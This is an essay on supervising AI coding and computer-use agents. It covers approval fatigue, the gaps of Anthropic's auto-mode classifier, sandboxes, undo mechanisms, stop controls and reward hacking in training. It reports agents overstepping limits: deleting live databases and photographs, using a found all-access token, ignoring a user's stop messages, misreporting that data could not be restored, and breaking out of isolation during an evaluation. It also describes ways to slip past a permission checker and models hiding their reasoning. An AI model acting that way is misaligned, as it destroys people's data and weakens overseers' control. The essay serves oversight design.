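The same users reject 39% of the plans that Claude presents. A plan arrives once, at a natural pause, and describes in ordinary language what the agent is about to do, so it is probably easier to judge than a line of shell code. But a user may reject a plan just because they want the work done another way, not because they saw a danger. The 39% therefore shows that people engage with plans, but it doesn't measure how much harm this prevents.

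Anthropic also looked for harm in real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had already flagged, using only accounts whose owners had agreed to this use of their data. A model graded each session for how bad the harm was and how clearly the user had asked for it. Among these flagged sessions, 6.3% of those with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode contained harm that the user hadn't explicitly requested and that was at least as bad as deleting rows from a live database.

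These percentages describe flagged sessions, so they are far higher than the rate across all sessions. More importantly, the users chose their own mode. In *Running auto mode in production*, another Anthropic article, Vorwerck (2026) describes how Chad Kunsman, an engineer at the payroll company Gusto, uses auto mode for most work but goes back to checking each call by hand when a session touches live infrastructure. If many users do the same, the manual sessions will contain more of the work that can go badly wrong, and more harm, however well people review it. This sorting could also explain why, as Anthropic notes, the gap held at every level of severity. In addition, if the model grading the sessions shares the classifier's blind spots, it will overlook the harms that the classifier let through.

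The reported gains in output have the same weakness. At businesses that adopted auto mode, its users submitted about 25% more pull requests (proposed code changes), but the keenest users may have switched first. The drop in interruptions is easier to believe because it follows directly from the design. Claude now works nine times longer between interruptions than under the old default. An engineer at Nuro, a self-driving-car company, started an agent at ten in the evening and found three pull requests waiting in the morning, which would be impossible if someone had to approve each command.

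### A model as the reviewer

By November 2026, every Claude Code plan started interactive sessions in auto mode, according to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026). As a result, another model now checks the agent's actions by default for many programmers.

As Anthropic first described it, the system sorts actions into three groups. Actions that only read or search go ahead at once. So do edits to files inside the project, because programmers can review and undo these later. Everything else, including shell commands, goes to the classifier. The classifier first gives a quick yes or no, blocking if in doubt, and then reasons at length only about the actions it blocked. This second step reduced wrong blocks from 8.5% to 0.4%, but on 52 real cases in which Claude had overstepped, it raised the share that the classifier missed from 6.6% to 17%.

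In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier detected the danger but wrongly judged that the user had permitted the action. For example, it treated a user's request to "clean up the PR" as consent to overwrite the shared history of the code. Anthropic said at the time that auto mode did not replace careful human review of high-stakes infrastructure, and its August announcement still advised people to review such changes themselves. The system hands the decision back to a person after it blocks three actions in a row or twenty in a session.

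One of Anthropic's headline results is weaker evidence for the classifier than it seems. The testing company Trajectory Labs made 720 attempts at prompt injection against three Claude models in auto mode, and none succeeded. But only 0.09% of attempts succeeded against Anthropic's latest models with no approval checks, so the models were resisting nearly all of these attacks on their own.

*Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026), an independent study, used a harder test. It included 128 requests in which the user's goal was clear but its limits weren't, such as cleaning up old files without saying whose. The agent took 253 actions that changed something. Auto mode let through 81.0% of those that went beyond what the user was entitled to ask for, partly because 36.8% of the 253 actions were edits inside the project, which the classifier didn't check. When the agent couldn't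 find the usual command for deleting something, it would edit the underlying file to the same effect. The invoice agent could do something similar if it lost access to the payment tool but could still edit the spreadsheet from which the bank takes its payment orders.

Even among the 160 actions that the classifier did examine, it missed 70.3% of the bad ones and wrongly blocked 31.9% of the good ones. Ji and colleagues don't think this contradicts Anthropic's 17%, because they chose ambiguous requests, while Anthropic's cases came from ordinary work.

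In November, Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) ran the same 128 tasks on newer versions of Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex and Alibaba's Qwen Code for *Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents*. The products' checkers approved between 54% and 93% of the out-of-scope actions. On these tasks, they hardly distinguished permitted actions from out-of-scope ones, blocking both at about the same rate.

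The explanation was that 132 of the 143 out-of-scope actions broke a rule that appeared neither in the user's request nor in anything the agent's tools had returned. In one task, the user asked the agent to delete stale files from a range of experiments. The benchmark's answer key allowed it to delete only the user's own files, but nobody had told the agent or the checker this. The researchers then added one sentence to each request stating what the agent could touch, and had the checkers judge the same actions again.

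| Product | Out-of-scope actions approved: before / after | Permitted actions blocked: before / after |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 67% / 8% | 42% / 2% |
| Codex | 92% / 20–26% | 10% / 3% |
| Qwen Code | 80% / 20% | 29% / 2% |

(Claude Code's checker approved 13 of 24 out-of-scope actions the first time and 16 of the same 24 on the repeat, so small differences here mean little.)

Using a stronger model as the checker did not have this effect. When the researchers put Claude Opus 5.5 in charge of Claude Code's approvals, it missed only 1 of 24 out-of-scope actions, but that was because it refused to answer whenever it reached the second stage, and Claude Code treats a refusal as a block. Stating the scope also changed what the agents did. In 384 new runs with the extra sentence, no agent proposed an out-of-scope action.

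The sentences came from the answer key, so they were complete and correct, which a busy clerk's instructions won't always be. I still think this is the most useful result on approvals so far, because it suggests that the supervisor's job is to supply information the classifier lacks. A classifier can check fifty commands without tiring, but the supervisor may know that the old files belong to a colleague who still needs them, and can say so once, at the start. Nobody has tested human reviewers on the 128 tasks, and a person looking at a command that contains only a file number might do no better than the models did.

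### When people do look

A person who reads the agent's work carefully can still miss errors in it. *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to testing whether people catch errors in the kind of work they can do themselves. Its 36 participants all knew basic Python, and each completed six short programming tasks with a coding agent. In two of the tasks, the agent's code contained a defect that the automatic checks didn't reveal. The instructions warned participants that these checks covered only basic functions.

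The participants fixed 28 of the 71 hidden defects. In 34 of the 43 misses, they rated their confidence in the result at 4 or 5 out of 5. Advanced programmers fixed 57% of the defects and beginners 17%, though there were only seven advanced programmers and six beginners. Being able to do the work therefore seems to make someone better at reviewing it, which supports the same-actions rule, but even the advanced programmers missed about two defects in five.

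Other tasks contained an error that made the checks fail visibly. In the task straight after such a failure, participants caught 12 of 24 hidden defects. When they had done one error-free task in between, they caught 1 of 11. The second figure comes from only six people, so the true drop could be much smaller, but it fits the general pattern that a visible failure makes people more careful only briefly.

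*Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* reports three Microsoft Research studies, of 12 people each, that tested whether better displays would help. The first used an ordinary display that listed everything the agent did. One task was to work out what a family would save by buying annual aquarium passes. In six of the twelve attempts, the agent couldn't find the price for a child and estimated it. Three of the six people noticed, and none of them got the right answer.

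The second study compared ways of summarising the agent's work. People spotted 39% of wrong answers when they saw a flowchart of the agent's steps, and 65% when they saw a list of the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. People who accepted a wrong answer often said the process had looked reasonable, and the flowchart showed them little except the process.

The researchers built the list into a new interface and tested it against the old one with 12 participants. Those who found an error took about 230 seconds with the new interface and 271 with the old one. Participants judged 77.1% of the answers correctly, up from 72.9% with the old interface. With so few people, both differences could be chance. When participants missed an error, their average confidence was higher with the new interface, at 4.8 on a seven-point scale compared with 3.6. The new interface showed green ticks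 next to the requirements the agent had marked as met, and some of those ticks were wrong.

In two other studies, supervision seemed to work better for avoiding trouble than for spotting it. For *Comparing Human Oversight Strategies for Computer-Use Agents* (2026), Chen, Zhang and colleagues had 48 people supervise agents on live websites under four arrangements, which differed in how much people delegated and how closely they stayed involved. The agents took fewer problematic actions when people worked from a plan, but the plan gave people no comparable advantage in stopping such an action once it was visible. In *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents* (2025), people fell for deceptive web designs less often in 14 of 16 tasks when they supervised an agent, largely because they ended the task whenever the agent did something unexpected. But they also paid less attention to the parts of the page that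 the agent wasn't using.

### What older automation already showed

People who studied control rooms and cockpits had already described similar problems. In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge observed that designers automate the tasks they can and leave the operator to watch for failures and take over. Taking over requires practice, which the operator no longer gets. Bainbridge also pointed out that if a computer makes decisions because it is faster and can weigh more information, a person can't verify them as they happen and can only judge whether they look acceptable.

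*The Out-of-the-Loop Performance Problem and Level of Control in Automation* (Endsley and Kiris, 1995) tested this with a navigation task. When the automated adviser failed, people who had been relying on it took longer to make decisions and had a poorer grasp of the situation. The loss was smaller when people had kept some control over the decisions. Endsley and Kiris attributed the difference to people passively receiving information instead of actively working it out. This may be part of why people do better with plans, which they help to write, than with prompts.

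In *Complacency and Bias in Human Use of Automation*, Parasuraman and Manzey (2010) reviewed the later research and found that people monitor automation poorly mainly when other tasks compete for their attention. Both experts and beginners do this, and practice alone doesn't prevent it. This is a problem for supervisors of agents, who have usually delegated the work to do something else. The Nuro engineer in Vorwerck's article, for example, runs three or four sessions at once and checks on them when needed.

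Mitchell and colleagues go further, worrying that developers will train agents on the approvals of tired supervisors. If an approval counts as a success, training will favour whatever gets approved, including confident summaries that are easy to skim. The supervisor's lapses would then make the next agent harder to supervise. They don't claim to have observed this.

The evidence for their claim that supervising weakens people's skills is also less direct than the evidence on attention. Much of it comes from older automation, people's accounts of their own experience, and studies of other uses of AI, such as essay writing. The drop from 17% to 5% in Anthropic's experiment happened within a session and shows fatigue, which may pass after a night's sleep. In the study by Dissanayake and colleagues, people who often used agents were no worse at resolving defects than people who rarely did, although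 36 people are too few to settle the question. Skill loss over months remains plausible, but nobody has followed supervisors for long enough to measure it.

Several of the remedies that Mitchell and colleagues list would take little effort to try. The firm could plant a known error among the invoice agent's drafts every week and see whether the clerk catches it, much as Anthropic's vendor did with the dangerous command. Planted errors measure attention directly, which the approval rate can't do. But planting them is also a form of surveillance, and a manager could use the results for purposes other than safety. The clerk could also enter some invoices without the agent each month, to stay in practice.

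Without such support, the approval prompt may mostly serve to assign blame. The research institute Data & Society (2026) warns that users risk becoming "liability sponges" when companies treat them as the safety mechanism without giving them the authority or resources to supervise. If a log shows that the clerk clicked "approve" on eighty drafts, the clerk is responsible for all of them, even if nobody could have read them properly in the time.

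### Teaching the supervisor first

John Schulman's proposal in *Keeping Humans in the Loop* would make approval much harder to give. The AI system would have to ask a person before any consequential action, such as making a large transaction or a decision that seriously affects someone, like firing them. The person would have to understand the reasons for the action and its benefits and drawbacks, rather than just press "Okay". The system might need to teach them the background first, and perhaps quiz them to check that they had understood it. The model would be trained to enforce this rule itself, rather than being held to it by an outside control.

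Schulman's proposal helps the supervisor understand the agent's action, whereas the same-actions rule limits the agent to actions the supervisor already understands. Suppose the invoice agent proposes moving the firm to a new payment provider. A clerk who knows nothing about payment providers would have to refuse under the judgement reading. Under Schulman's proposal, the agent would explain the fees and risks, and the clerk might then be able to decide.

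Schulman calls the idea "deeply flawed" and names two problems. There would be strong pressure to drop the requirement because it slows everything down. More seriously, regulators might protect human jobs, as in New York's subway, which still has conductors because their union lobbied for them.

Ten minutes of teaching is reasonable for a new payment provider but not for each of several hundred tool calls an hour, so the proposal needs a good definition of "consequential". With one, it would remove most of the prompts that wear people out, and a quiz is hard to pass without thinking.

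Another problem, which Schulman doesn't mention, is that the agent teaching the supervisor is also the one asking for permission. If the agent has misunderstood the task, it will teach the supervisor its misunderstanding, and the quiz will test whether the supervisor has learned it. Anthropic hides the agent's explanations from its classifier so that the agent can't talk the classifier into a bad decision. In Anthropic's tests, the classifier did worse when it could read the agent's messages and the results of its tool calls. It isn't clear that people are harder to persuade. In the Microsoft studies, a clearer account of the agent's work made people more confident in wrong answers.

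The supervisor could compare the lesson with the agent's written reasoning, but this check is becoming weaker. In *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026), the UK AI Security Institute reported that leading models increasingly solve hard problems without writing out any reasoning, and have become better at controlling, when asked, what their reasoning shows. The institute says that other methods can't yet fully replace visible reasoning. Schulman's proposal would be safer if a second model or a person, rather than the agent, wrote the lesson, or at least the quiz. For a recurring decision such as a change of bank account, a person could write the questions once: "Whom did you phone, and where did you get the number?"

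### Loosening review in stages

In a Utah pilot, by contrast, physicians review an AI system's decisions closely only while the system is new. Bruce (2026), in *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions*, reports that in October 2026 the state allowed an AI system from the company Nolla Health to issue first prescriptions for acne. The system can choose only from a short list of treatments that patients apply to the skin. For the first 100 patients, a physician approves every prescription before it takes effect. For the next 400, physicians review the decisions afterwards, and from then on they check a sample each week.

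The first stage satisfies the same-actions rule on all three readings, because a physician is allowed to prescribe these treatments, knows how to prescribe them, and can judge whether the system has chosen well. The later stages keep the same short list but no longer require a check before each action. ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026) mentions two other new pilots in the state, one for prescription refills and one for care plans in pelvic floor therapy.

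Staged review suits what researchers have found about attention. A hundred decisions are few enough for a physician to take each one seriously, and nobody has to stay alert indefinitely for an error that almost never comes. What the stages can establish depends on simple statistics. If the system makes a bad choice for a share p of patients, the chance that the first n prescriptions are all good is

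(1 − p)ⁿ

With p = 3% and n = 100, this is about 5%. So if the physicians find nothing wrong in the first 100 cases, an error rate above 3% is unlikely, but a rate of 2% is still plausible. After 500 cases without an error, the limit falls to about 0.6%. These limits assume that physicians notice every bad prescription. If they notice only half, the limits double. The limits also assume that later patients resemble the early ones and that the company doesn't change the model.

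An error rate somewhere under 1% may be acceptable for a mild skin treatment but might not be for opioids, and 500 cases would be too few to show whether the rate is low enough for them. The approach therefore depends at least as much on the short list as on the physicians.

The Utah Department of Commerce's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026) runs for twelve months from the day the system becomes available. It relaxes certain rules for Nolla but states that this is not an endorsement. Patients who are physically harmed keep their legal remedies under any law that the agreement doesn't waive.

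A firm could introduce the invoice agent in the same way. The clerk would approve the first 100 drafts one by one, review the next 400 at the end of each day and then check a weekly sample. The clerk would always approve changes to bank accounts one by one. The clerk would notice a rising error rate in the weekly samples within a few weeks, but by then the firm would already have paid the incorrect invoices outside those samples.

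## Containing, undoing and stopping an agent's actions

The firm could avoid paying incorrect invoices, without anyone approving each step, if the agent worked in a sandbox that had no access to the bank. The sandbox would hold copies of the supplier records, the payment history and the morning's invoices. The agent could compare every invoice with ten years of payments, run scripts the clerk couldn't read, and discard its work and start again. Only a batch of drafts would leave the sandbox, and the clerk would check it.

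This approach limits the effects of actions instead of the actions themselves. Even the ten-year search, which the ability reading of the same-actions rule would forbid, is harmless in a sandbox as long as the sandbox contains its effects and the clerk can judge the results.

### The parts of a sandbox

Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* describes how Claude Code's sandbox limits commands' access to files and the network. Commands can read and change files in the project folder, but the operating system blocks changes to files outside it. Commands can reach the internet only through a proxy, a program outside the sandbox that forwards requests only to approved addresses and asks the user about new ones.

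Neither limit works well alone. If planted instructions took over an agent with unrestricted internet access, it could send the user's login keys to an attacker. An agent that could change any file could alter the system to escape the sandbox and then use the network.

The limits also have to cover any program that the agent's commands start. Otherwise the agent could write and run a script to do something it isn't allowed to do directly. In Claude Code, the operating system applies the same limits to all of these programs.

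A user's credentials should stay outside the agent's sandbox. When Claude Code runs in Anthropic's cloud, the user's login for GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code, never enters the sandbox. The agent gets a restricted credential that it presents to a second proxy. The proxy attaches the real login only after it checks the restricted credential and confirms that the agent is sending its changes to the one branch (a separate line of work) set for that session.

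That proxy is also the exit for the agent's work. Changes on a separate branch don't affect the finished product until someone merges them, so a programmer can first read a list of the lines the agent added and removed. For the invoice agent, the exit could be a page that shows each draft beside the original invoice, with a "release" button that works only from the clerk's account.

Files the agent leaves behind can still cause harm later. Anthropic warns that an agent may be able to write to folders from which Claude Code loads its settings, and could leave instructions there that run outside the sandbox the next time someone starts the program. Anthropic advises users to check the writable folders after an unattended run. Any permitted internet connection can also leak data that the agent can read. And a sandbox doesn't hide documents from the company that runs the model, because the model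 has to receive whatever the agent reads.

### A folder, a session or another computer

Deployers can put these limits around a single folder, a separate session on the user's computer, or a whole machine elsewhere.

| | Restricted project folder | Separate Windows session | Disposable cloud machine |
|---|---|---|---|
| What it protects | Files outside the folder | The user's desktop, clipboard and open windows | The user's whole computer |
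| What the agent can still damage | The project itself | Any folder the user has shared | Anything it can reach over the network |
| Main work of setting it up | Listing folders and internet addresses | Choosing which folders and programs to share | Copying in files and connecting accounts |
| Suitable work | Writing code beside a programmer | Long tasks that need a desktop | Unattended or risky work |

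The restricted folder is the lightest option and has the most gaps. Claude Code's built-in version limits only shell commands. File-editing tools and connections to outside services run directly on the user's computer, so Anthropic considers the built-in version insufficient for fully unattended work. A separate package can put the whole program inside the same limits.

An agent running in a separate session has its own account and desktop. Microsoft's *Windows platform security for AI agents* (2026) explains that this keeps the agent from typing into the user's windows or reading what the user copies. Microsoft also says that, for common tasks, a session needs less computing power than a full virtual machine, which is a simulated computer with its own operating system. But if the user has shared the Documents folder, the agent can delete the real documents.

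A company that runs an agent on a cloud machine can discard the whole machine if something goes wrong. Microsoft also plans small, fast virtual machines on the user's own device, partly because research shows that models are getting better at escaping ordinary sandboxes.

The danger an agent poses depends more on what it can access than on where it runs. An invoice agent running in the cloud with access to the firm's bank login is more dangerous than one running on the clerk's laptop without that access.

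### What a sandbox saves and costs

Sandboxing reduced permission prompts by 84% in Anthropic's internal use. Fewer prompts should mean less approval fatigue, and the remaining ones would be more worth reading because most would concern attempts to leave the sandbox. But the figure comes from the company that makes the product, and it measures interruptions rather than harm. Anthropic also doesn't report how much legitimate work the sandbox blocked, which a deployer would need to know to weigh the drawbacks.

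According to Anthropic, the package that encloses all of Claude Code initially blocks internet access and lets it change almost no folders. The user has to permit changes to the project folder and to Claude Code's settings and temporary folders, and access to each internet address the work requires, including those for signing in. If the settings file is missing, the program still starts with the strict defaults, so a successful start doesn't show that the user's settings have loaded. On Linux, the package lists the files to protect when it starts, so it may miss files in projects the agent creates later.

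In its article on auto mode, Anthropic calls sandboxing "safe but high-maintenance". Each new capability needs configuring, and any task that requires the network or the user's own machine breaks the isolation. If the invoice agent needs exchange rates, someone has to permit one more website, which adds little risk, but permitting a connection to the bank would put the firm's money at risk.

### Lee's case for containment

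In his essay for Understanding AI, Timothy B. Lee argues that limits of this kind make agents fairly easy to control. He was responding to Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and others, who warned in a 2024 paper that competition might force companies and governments to cut back on costly human checks of AI decisions. Lee thinks companies and governments can get the benefits of AI without handing over control.

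A company can apply the principle of least privilege by starting a fresh copy of an agent for each task, in a sandbox with only the files for that task. Nobody has to watch the agent work, and if the result is bad, the user can delete that copy and try again.

If the result is good, it goes through the checks that software companies already use for people's work. They keep old versions so they can reverse a change, run automatic tests, have an experienced developer review the code, and may release the change to 1% of users first. Lee sees the same pattern of proposing, reviewing and executing in factories, lawsuits and clinical trials. An agent might design a factory in five minutes, but building it takes months, so a week of review adds little to the schedule. Reviewers also know things the agent doesn't, such as what a customer said in private. Banks and hospitals already accept slow procedures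 because a serious mistake would do more harm than the delay.

Lee is convincing about work that ends in a proposal, such as code, a blueprint or a legal brief. But many agents do work such as repairing a failing website, answering customers or paying suppliers, which requires changing something outside the sandbox, and those changes take effect in seconds. If a repair had to be reviewed for a week first, the website would be unavailable during that time.

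Some live work can still be turned into a proposal for a person to approve. The invoice agent can prepare eighty payments and hold them until the clerk releases them, which delays them by a few hours. A repair agent can test its fix on a copy of the website, but the copy may lack whatever caused the fault, and someone eventually has to let the agent change the real site.

Another objection, from a reader's comment under the essay, is that a sandbox works only if the agent can't break out of it, and human approval works only if the agent can't talk people into approving bad plans. This objection doesn't depend on superintelligence, which Lee says he doesn't really believe in, because isolation can fail with models that already exist. In July 2026, supposedly isolated agents in an OpenAI security evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, as the evaluator METR described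 the following month.

### Actions that someone can take back

When an agent has to work on live systems, a supervisor can still limit harm by making the agent's actions reversible or by previewing their effects.

A dry run lists what a command would change without changing anything. Terraform, a program that creates and deletes rented servers and databases, has one command that shows a plan and another that carries it out. Railway, a company that hosts software and databases, offers something similar for several changes at once. Abdelwahab explains in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that* that these changes wait in a list and take effect only when the user presses "deploy". A dry run helps only if somebody reads it and the program's information about the live system is correct.

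A snapshot records the state of a system so that someone can return to it. The software-building service Replit saves a project's code, files, conversation with the agent and connected databases together, according to its *Checkpoints and Rollbacks*. Neon, which supplies the databases, makes such copies quickly by storing only the data that changes afterwards, and typically keeps the history for up to seven days. Restoring a snapshot also removes any good changes made since. If an agent damages a shop's database at nine and customers place forty orders by noon, restoring the nine o'clock version loses the orders unless someone enters them again.

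Delayed deletion hides data at once but erases it later. Railway (2026) keeps deleted storage volumes for 48 hours. Such a delay helps only when

time until someone notices + time to respond < length of the delay

People notice within minutes if a live database disappears. But if an agent deletes an archive at six on a Friday evening, the 48 hours end on Sunday, before anyone comes back to work.

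Staged release gives a change to a few users before everyone else. It suits new software, where a fault that reaches 1% of users does about a hundredth of the harm if someone notices it before the wider release. It doesn't help when an agent deletes a database that everyone shares.

If an action can't be undone, a company can require a second person to approve it, as AWS did after the Kiro outage. That person has to check the action properly, so it makes sense to require approval only for the few actions that nobody can reverse.

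The invoice agent's actions differ widely in this respect:

| Action | Who can undo it? | For how long? |
|---|---|---|
| Create a draft invoice | The clerk | Until someone approves the payment |
| Change a supplier's phone number | The clerk, if the log keeps the old one | As long as the log exists |
| Change a supplier's bank account | The clerk | Until the next payment to that supplier |
| Delete a supplier's record | An administrator, from a backup | As long as the backup lasts |
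| Schedule a payment | The clerk | Until the bank sends it |
| Pay a supplier twice | The supplier, by returning the money | As long as the supplier is able and willing |
| Pay a fraudster | Sometimes the bank | Until the fraudster moves the money |
| Send an email | Nobody, though the clerk can send a correction | Not at all |

The clerk could take all of these actions, so the same-actions rule doesn't distinguish between them. The change of bank account is easy to misjudge, because the clerk can reverse it with a few clicks on Monday but by Tuesday may be unable to recover money already paid to the new account. The accounting system could hold payments to any new account for two working days, giving the clerk time to phone the supplier.

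### Three deleted databases

In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, the founder of a community for software businesses, was testing Replit's agent when it deleted a live database during a freeze, when it was supposed to change nothing. Fortune (2025) reports that the database held records on more than 1,200 executives and 1,190 companies. The agent then told Lemkin that restoring the data wouldn't work, but he was able to restore it.

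Lemkin's freeze was evidently only an instruction, not enforced by permissions, since the agent could still change the database. An agent used for development could also reach live data. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, said that this "should never be possible". The company began separating development databases from live ones automatically, and started work on a mode in which the agent can only plan. Lemkin could presumably have deleted the same data, but he had no reason to break his own freeze.

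A backup existed, and The Stack quotes Masad as saying that users could restore an entire project with one click. But Lemkin first relied on the agent to tell him whether he could undo its mistake. A supervisor needs to learn from another source, before the agent starts, whether its actions can be undone.

The second case, from February 2026, involved live systems from the start. Alexey Grigorev, who runs a platform for online courses, describes it in *How I Dropped Our Production Database* on his blog, alexeyondata. He had Claude Code use Terraform to set up another website alongside the platform. Terraform keeps a file that records which servers and databases it manages, but Grigorev had left this file on his old computer, so Terraform started creating everything again. He noticed the long list of new items, stopped the agent and told it to delete only the duplicates.

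Grigorev then copied the old file across so that the agent could compare the two sets. The agent replaced the current file with the old one, and Grigorev didn't notice. When the agent proposed having Terraform destroy what Terraform had created, Grigorev thought this sounded sensible and let it go ahead. But the file now in use listed the real course platform, so the command deleted two and a half years of students' work, along with the automatic snapshots.

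Grigorev could have typed the command himself, and he had a chance to stop it. The same-actions rule would have prevented the deletion only on the judgement reading, because he needed to check which file was in place to know what the command would destroy. The platform lacked protection against deletion, and it had no backups that Terraform couldn't reach. Grigorev accepts the blame. Claude had advised keeping the two websites separate, and he had overruled it to save perhaps $5 to $10 a month.

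AWS found a snapshot that Grigorev couldn't see and restored the database after 24 hours. He now keeps separate backups and has switched on deletion protection. Every night a program builds a new database from the latest backup and tests it with a simple query. The agent no longer runs Terraform commands. Grigorev reads each plan and carries out any destructive actions himself, which takes more of his time, but the agent still helps with planning.

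The third database belonged to PocketOS, which provides software to car rental companies. Tom's Hardware's *Claude-powered AI coding agent deletes entire company database in 9 seconds* gives the account of the company's founder, Jer Crane. In April 2026 the coding agent Cursor, running Claude Opus 4.6, was working on a test version of the company's system when its login details failed to match. It tried to fix this by deleting a storage volume on Railway, assuming this would affect only the test version. The deletion took nine seconds and removed the live database.

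The agent had found an access token on the user's machine. According to Abdelwahab, who works for Railway, the token gave access to everything in the account, though Railway also offers tokens with narrower access. Crane could therefore have deleted the database too. But in Railway's dashboard, which people normally use, the deletion would have been delayed by 48 hours. The API erased the volume immediately, without confirmation. Here, making the agent use the human interface would have saved the data. Railway instead added the same 48-hour delay to the API, which also covers scripts and barely inconveniences users.

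Crane first believed that only a three-month-old backup had survived, and spent hours helping customers reconstruct bookings from payment records and emails. Railway later recovered the data. It keeps separate copies in another location for disasters, and says the deletion had only made the customer's backups look unavailable. It now delays deleting backups as well.

The PocketOS case supports Lee's argument, because the task concerned a test system and a sandbox without the token or a connection to Railway's API would have stopped the deletion. Anthropic's examples of what auto mode should block include an agent that hits a login error and searches for other tokens, so this behaviour was not a freak event. Grigorev's case is harder for Lee, because an agent that manages live servers must be able to reach them.

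### Whose copy saved the data

Someone other than the user often provided the undo that saved these databases. The AI Incident Database records the investor Nick Davidov's claim that in February 2026 Anthropic's agent Claude Cowork, asked to tidy a desktop, used terminal commands to delete about 15 years of family photographs. Files deleted that way usually skip the recycle bin, so the agent again used a less protected method than most people do. Apple's support staff helped Davidov recover the files through iCloud. In November, a law professor recovered a year of lecture notes from Dropbox after Claude deleted them while renumbering pages, according to Tom's Hardware's *Rogue AI tasked with renumbering pages accidentally deletes law professor's entire syllabus*.

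Such luck isn't guaranteed. Tom's Hardware's *Unsupervised AI agent reportedly deletes TV show’s entire edit weeks before release* describes how an agent with access to a Swedish production server reportedly deleted a finished season of *The Challenge* in 2026. The backup had failed, so the editors had to cut the season again from the raw footage. The broadcaster, TV4, investigated and blamed "the human factor" rather than AI. Either way, a regular backup test like Grigorev's would probably have revealed the failure.

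All of these are stories that someone chose to publish, so they can't show how often agents delete things or how often people get them back.

### Stopping an agent in time

Summer Yue, who works on AI alignment at Meta, had told the agent OpenClaw to confirm with her before acting on her inbox. Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails* reports that in February 2026 the agent deleted hundreds of emails anyway. Yue repeatedly messaged it from her phone to stop, but it continued until she ran to the computer that hosted it.

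The agent had behaved well on a small test inbox. Slashdot's *Meta AI Security Researcher Said an OpenClaw Agent Ran Amok* says Yue believes the larger inbox triggered compaction, in which a harness shortens a long conversation to make room. The shortened version can leave out an instruction to ask first. Ahmed (2026), in *The world’s largest tech gathering is talking about ‘accountability laundering’*, reports that Yue called this a "rookie mistake".

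Yue could have deleted the same emails herself in a few clicks. She lacked two controls outside the model: an approval step that the harness enforced and a stop command that worked from her phone. The stop command would need to end the program, because the model may process a typed "stop" late or fail to follow it.

Ending the program may not be enough. To stop the invoice agent completely, the clerk or an administrator would have to:

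1. end the harness, so that the model can make no more calls;
2. end any scripts the agent has started, including those on other computers;
3. suspend its account and cancel its access tokens;
4. cancel payments and emails that are waiting to go out.

If the agent runs on a disposable cloud machine, switching off the machine completes the first step and stops any scripts running there, but it doesn't recall a payment order that has already reached the bank. Someone should also rehearse the whole procedure, because a stop halfway through a batch can leave some payments entered in the accounts but not sent.

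A stop button works only if someone presses it. Fadilpašić (2026), in *I broke something*, reports that a Claude Code agent deleted 48,000 files in just over 100 seconds. That is more than 400 files a second, so a supervisor who noticed at once and took ten seconds to react would still have lost over 4,000. An automatic limit of 100 deletions would have stopped the agent in about a quarter of a second. It would also interrupt a legitimate clean-up of 5,000 files, but the supervisor could raise the limit for that job. Claude Code's auto mode has a related control that ends the program if the classifier keeps blocking actions and no person is available to ask.

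The EU's AI Act will require some of these controls for high-risk AI systems. Under Article 14, providers must design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand the system's abilities and limits, watch for malfunctions, interpret its output correctly and stay aware of the tendency to rely on it too much. They must also be able to disregard, override or reverse its output, and to interrupt the system with a "stop" button or a similar procedure that halts it in a safe state.

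*EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026), in The National Law Review, reports that an amendment postponed the duties for high-risk systems. The duties now apply from 2 December 2027 to listed uses such as hiring and credit scoring, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products such as medical devices. Paying suppliers' invoices is not a listed use, so the invoice agent would probably fall outside Article 14.

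Article 14 comes closest to the judgement reading of the same-actions rule, since it requires overseers to understand a system well enough to correct it, but not to be able to do its work themselves. A stop button might satisfy much of the article's wording about interruption, but if an agent deletes 400 files a second, most of the protection would have to come from automatic limits.

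## Training agents to follow only plans people understand

A cap on deletions, like a permission or an approval prompt, applies to actions one at a time. An agent can pass every such check and still carry out a plan that nobody would recognise. Suppose the accounting system compares each invoice with the original order and marks the draft "matched" if the amounts agree. Clerks create drafts and correct orders after price changes every week, so the invoice agent can do both too. If it first changes the order to agree with the invoice and then creates the draft, the system will mark the draft "matched" even when the supplier has overcharged the firm.

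A rule against changing orders would prevent this, but somebody has to think of it first, and there are too many combinations to go through. An agent that chooses among 20 tools at each of 10 steps has

20¹⁰ = 10,240,000,000,000

possible sequences, or about 10 trillion. A person who checked one every second would need about 325,000 years. Most of the sequences are useless or amount to the same thing, but the count also leaves out the names and amounts in each call, which multiply the possibilities again.

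*MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025), a Google DeepMind paper, describes the same limit to lists of safe actions. Such lists work where people know which actions are risky and an agent has few ways to reach any given result, but on an ordinary computer an agent usually has very many ways.

Some researchers have therefore tried to train agents to use only plans that people would follow themselves or could at least understand.

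### How training produces strange plans

In reinforcement learning (RL), a model attempts tasks and receives a score, called a reward. Training then makes the behaviour that earned high rewards more likely. Nobody has to show the model how to do the task, so it can find methods that its designers never considered.

Some of those methods are unwelcome, because a reward rarely captures everything the designer wants. Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, recalls a program that learned to circle in one place in a boat-racing game, hitting the same bonus repeatedly without finishing the race. Earning a high reward in a way the designer wouldn't want is called reward hacking. Agents with tools have more ways to do this, because their tool calls can influence the information that determines the reward. *Proof-of-Use* (2025) describes one form of reward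 hacking in research agents as "tool-call hacking".

If the invoice agent's reward were the share of drafts marked "matched", RL could well teach the agent to change the orders. Farquhar and colleagues would call this a multi-step reward hack, because it takes at least two steps that achieve nothing separately. Changing an order earns no reward by itself, and a draft for an inflated invoice fails the check unless someone has changed the order first.

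### Staying close to what people do

Developers of language models commonly discourage reward hacking by penalising the model for moving too far from a "base" model, which has only learned to predict text that people wrote. Training then maximises

reward − λ × KL(agent ‖ base)

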